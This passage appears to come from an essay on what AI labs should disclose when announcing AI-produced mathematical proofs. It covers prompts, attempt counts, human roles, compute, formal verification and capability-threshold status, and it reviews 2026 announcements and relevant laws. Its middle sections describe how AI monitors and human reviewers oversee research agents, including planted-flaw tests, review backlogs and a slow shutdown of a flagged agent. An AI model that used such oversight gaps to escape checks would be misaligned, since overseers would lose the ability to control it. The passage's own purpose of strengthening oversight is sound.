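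The declaration has no numbered recommendations for AI companies. This is a serious gap, because a company that publishes proofs on its own website doesn't need a journal. The Leiden working group does ask joint projects between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as everyone else and to let employees speak openly about company policy.

Peer review would also leave some questions open, because referees see only what the authors submit. A referee can readily notice a missing citation, but a journal would have to request the prompts and the list of failed runs. Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper even though a reviewer had asked for the code and never received it.

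Axel Boldt would require anyone who reports a result from a language model to provide an explanation written by a person, a formalization, and the exact prompts, model and harness. He worries that prompting could become a secret art, like solving cubic equations in the sixteenth century, when mathematicians hid their method. A model's output varies from run to run, so a published prompt doesn't make a result exactly repeatable. But other people can run the prompt several times and compare the outputs, much as chemists repeat a reaction in which chance plays a part. Boldt doesn't require the formal proof to be tidy enough for Mathlib, since few people have the skills to do that.

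The most complete list is the checklist that Jiang and colleagues propose in *From Solvers to Research*. Authors would fill in each of seven items or mark it as not applicable:

1. The exact problem, any formal version of it, and known differences between the two.
2. What the proof checker verified, and which axioms and software the check relies on.
3. The model, prompts, tools, computing and rules for when to stop.
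4. The problems attempted, the failed or excluded branches, and the denominator behind any success rate.
5. Where to find the code, logs and proof files, and what is missing from them.
6. What people did, including selection and correction, and who is responsible for the final claim.
7. How the authors searched for earlier work, who reviewed the result, and which objections remain.

Where lawful and practical, authors would add a "replay bundle" of the exact prompts, the raw runs, the output of every tool and the unsuccessful branches. The unsuccessful branches are especially valuable because neither the Leiden working group nor Boldt asks for an attempt count.

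Tian and Narayanan want authors to report separately on how a problem was formulated, solved, verified and explained, with a grade for each stage. Their scale for the reasoning in a proof runs from A-0, when nobody has completely checked it, to A-3, when a proof assistant has. The weakest essential step limits the overall grade. For example, Papailiopoulos used AI agents to estimate how much information can get through a channel that randomly deletes bits. The numerical parts came with exact certificates, but Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer a grade of A-0 for the reasoning and treat the overall result as provisional.

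Academic authors often disclose too little as well. Tian and Narayanan list eight recent results whose authors named the AI models they used but didn't give enough detail to show whether they had used a single prompt or a long exchange.

In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) show that a small team can do much better. They used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex to obtain five results about Banach spaces, which are infinite-dimensional spaces with a notion of length. They name the person who proposed each problem, explain that the model produced the arguments and that people checked and edited them, and post the original AI outputs online. They also accept responsibility for the mathematics and state that the proofs have not been formally verified.

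### Who answers for the result

AI companies have not adopted the declaration's rule about authorship. Two months after the declaration appeared, Anthropic released a paper on the zeros of the zeta function that lists Claude as the author (Claude, 2026). A footnote attributes both the argument and its verification to Claude. Two Anthropic mathematicians "take responsibility for its communication", which is much narrower than the responsibility the Leiden working group wants people to accept.

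In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected more strongly to Levent Alpöge's proof in November. It wrote that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it, and called for democratic oversight of AI companies. The association also doubted that any mathematician could confirm the proof with certainty, but the kernel checks have largely resolved that doubt.

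The complaint about responsibility is stronger for things Lean can't check. A laboratory could name one person responsible for the citations and another responsible for its account of how much the staff helped, without claiming that either discovered the theorem.

### What safety requires

The mathematicians' lists include only the details about the model that other mathematicians would need to repeat the work. Boldt asks for its exact version, and Jiang and colleagues ask for whatever identifiers and settings are available. None of the four proposals covers whether the model is still in training, what else the company uses it for, or how it compares with the thresholds in the company's safety framework.

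This is understandable, because the lists are for people who write and review mathematics papers. The Leiden working group also objects to companies using mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning ability. But readers will draw conclusions about a model's general ability from a famous proof anyway, and they can't correct those conclusions without information about the model.

The aims of mathematics and safety can conflict. Tao suggests authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. That would protect mathematicians from large numbers of unreadable proofs. But it might also have kept Alpöge's proof private for months or years, and that proof is some of the best public evidence of what Claude can do with expert guidance.

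Four more facts would fill most of the gap:

- The model's internal name and the date of the version that produced the result.
- Whether training is continuing.
- What the company is using the model for internally.
- The result of its latest tests against each relevant capability threshold, or a statement that the company hasn't finished them.

None of these would help a competitor build the model, and together they might take a paragraph.

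Apollo Research's report on AI-led research has a broader purpose. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to know how far companies have handed the work of developing AI over to AI agents. They consider the share of code that AI writes a poor guide, because it is already close to its maximum. They propose measuring how well people still review the agents' work, and which decisions people still make:

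| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Whether review catches problems | Plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers |
| How fast people respond | Add up the time from an agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a fix |
| Who directs research | Grade each type of task from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and mark any line of research in which AI leads every task |
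| What agents can do without permission | Report how much computing they can assign to their own experiments |
| Which decisions people keep | List those decisions, plant flawed proposals to see whether people reject them, and report any decision an agent made anyway |

The report's figures show why it emphasizes review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. If one incident produced 5,000 warnings, reviewers would need nearly two years to read them all at that pace. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

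Planting flaws is an established way to test human attention. US airport security officers, for example, see fictitious weapons projected onto their X-ray screens. But a company's reviewers may do better when they suspect a test, so the share of planted flaws they catch would probably overstate how well they catch real ones.

Apollo Research evaluates AI companies' systems, so it has an interest in recommending more outside assessment. Its measures are still useful additions to a discovery claim. A discovery is much better evidence of automated research if agents, rather than staff, chose the problem, assigned the computing and decided when to change direction. The company would have to report who made those choices.

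### What laboratories disclosed in 2026

The next table compares seven announcements, including any documents that came with them. "Yes" means the laboratory gave outsiders enough to use, and "partly" means it gave a summary or left out something important. A question mark means the answer is unclear from published accounts of the release.

| Announcement | Model | Prompt | Transcript | Human role | Compute | Attempt count | Formalization | Threshold status |
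|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | no | yes, in the proof document | partly | partly | partly | no | a month later | no |
| Cycle double cover (July) | partly | yes | no | partly | partly | no | yes | no |
| Jacobian counterexample (July) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | not needed | no |
| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |
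| Ten Astra results (August) | partly | ? | partly | partly | partly | no | yes | ? |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | partly | no | no | partly | yes | partly | yes | no |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | partly | no | no | partly | no | no | yes | no |

Laboratories shared formal proofs most freely, which settle what is now the least disputed question. No announcement has a "yes" for threshold status. The proof document accompanying OpenAI's web page on the unit distance result contains the full prompt, although the page doesn't mention it and Boldt lists it as missing. The Jacobian post disclosed the least, but this matters less because readers could check the counterexample themselves and Claude Fable 5 was already on sale.

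No row has a "yes" for the attempt count either. OpenAI did better with its October collection by reporting how many problems the model had attempted, but the table leaves that collection out because its papers are too varied to fit in one row.

Zhang (2026) reports in China's Science and Technology Daily that an internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Zhang also reports that no mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours after Anthropic. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Time-stamped records from both companies would help show whether they reached the shared ideas independently.

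Anthropic's August release on the zeta function has the fullest record of failures. Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, prompted the model, and that it wrote 31 million output tokens over two sessions, about 1/4,000 of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. The model tried 650 ideas without success before the second session produced the result. A companion volume, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, sorts that session's 60 subagents by the outcome of their work. Thirty made attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused, 13 checked other agents' work, and only two supplied the core ideas.

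Yet the release contains three different descriptions of what Sumner did. In the announcement, he mostly sent messages of encouragement. In the footnote to the paper, he "guided the investigation". According to the companion volume, he also suggested initial ideas for three mathematical approaches, asked for new directions when the first ones failed, and told Claude to raise its result from one half to two thirds. None of the three approaches led to the proof, so Anthropic was right that the mathematics came from Claude. But a reader who saw only the announcement would not know that a person had offered any mathematical ideas.

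Claude rewrote the logs into a readable companion volume, which no person edited. In two places, the volume follows the logs rather than Claude's later summaries, because those summaries had misattributed something. A volume like this is a good starting point for readers, but somebody needs access to the logs to check it.

### Who should see what

Publishing every log would not solve the problem. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes work would take one person about 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. Some logs also contain information that a company can reasonably keep private. Different information should therefore go to different people:

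| Audience | Information | Why this audience |
|---|---|---|
| The public, on the day of the announcement | The model and its date, the main prompts, what people decided, tokens used, problems and runs attempted, the formal statement, and threshold status | It is short, and people need it to interpret the headline |
| Embedded assessors | Full transcripts, raw chains of thought, staff messages, training-data records, and the model itself | They can search long records and keep secrets |
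| Government | Evidence about thresholds, internal uses, monitoring failures, and decisions handed to agents | It can prepare for a danger or order a company to act |

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside a laboratory. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

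Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is apt for access, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

These arrangements are for assessing safety, but assessors could also check discovery claims. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs could have established when the Navier–Stokes agents first received the versions with an outside force, and whether the staff's prompts contained a mathematical hint. Publishing these findings in two sentences would have revealed no secrets. The assessors might need a mathematician's help to recognize a hint, and they would have to work quickly because most readers form their opinion of a discovery within a few days.

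The agreed scope of an outside assessment can also shrink. Pistillo and colleagues consider METR's study of research speed at Anthropic the most extensive outside assessment so far, but they report that it was heavily redacted and that a planned check on how much computing the company devotes to safety was dropped midway. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

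### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. The law requires a public report on a model only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a company can announce a theorem from an internal model without publishing a report on that model.

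SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that. If he counted operations as the law does, these models fall outside the definition, although Anthropic can still apply its framework to them voluntarily. A compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

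The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it covers more models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess risks during development and to give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each systemic-risk model. But the report is due around the time the company places the model on the European market. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was still in training when it produced its proof, so the discovery would have come before any such report.

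Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a laboratory to disclose its prompts, how many attempts it made or what its staff did. Journals and professional organizations are better placed to enforce these disclosures, which are matters of scientific honesty. Threshold status, however, concerns public safety. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards center to define what companies must report about their use of AI agents, either confidentially to officials or in the reports that state laws already require. The center could also require a company that announces a result from an internal model to state at the same time where the model stands against the company's own thresholds.

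### Objections to disclosure

Trade secrets are a fair reason to keep full transcripts private, but not to withhold most of what the public needs to judge a claim. Anthropic published a long account of an unreleased model's failed ideas, which revealed more than an attempt count or a list of staff decisions would. Assessors embedded in the laboratory can read the material that stays private.

The risk of misuse depends on the subject. A prompt for proving a theorem about networks is harmless, apart from whatever it teaches people about coordinating agents. A transcript from a search for weaknesses in encryption could help criminals, and one from a biology project could contain dangerous methods. Security researchers usually tell the people who can fix a weakness before publishing the details. Laboratories could do the same, while still disclosing the model, the human role and the number of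 attempts right away.

Keeping records also takes work, but most of it is automatic. The harness can save prompts, token counts and failed runs as they happen, and Claude wrote the zeta function volume without a human editor. Summarizing long exchanges between a researcher and a model takes more effort. Tian and Narayanan ask only for an informative account of the main contributions, not the origin of every step. This seems a fair standard for a mathematician who asked a chatbot to check one lemma, but a company that spends millions of dollars on a single result can afford to do more.

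Some authors will think it unfair that they must publish their prompts when nobody asks other mathematicians to document their inspiration. Boldt replies that authors who report a model's results do much less work and should therefore face a higher burden of proof. This reply is weak because Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and mathematicians don't usually ask for more evidence even when a colleague finds a proof easily.

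Authors need such records only to support a claim about the AI system. An author who claims only to have proved a theorem must give readers a proof and proper citations, whether or not they used AI. A laboratory could avoid the extra obligation by announcing the theorem and saying nothing about the system, but few would want to, because these announcements are usually meant to show what the system can do.

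The most difficult objection is that disclosure may hurt the people who are honest. Tao writes that mathematicians must avoid "at all costs" a situation in which authors hide their use of AI to escape their peers' criticism. He discloses that AI helped him search the literature, make diagrams and turn his slides into the essay. Companies face a similar temptation to withhold information. The attempt count OpenAI gave in October let critics calculate a low success rate, while nobody can calculate a success rate for the ten results it published in August. OpenAI also volunteered that its staff had redirected the Navier–Stokes agents, which gave readers good reason to question how autonomous the agents were.

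Readers and journalists can reduce the penalty for disclosure by treating a missing number as a reason for doubt. Journals can require the same disclosures from everyone, so that an author who admits to using AI doesn't stand out. A company that admits it hasn't finished its threshold tests will still attract worse headlines than a rival that never mentions them. Only a law requiring both companies to disclose their testing status would remove that disadvantage.
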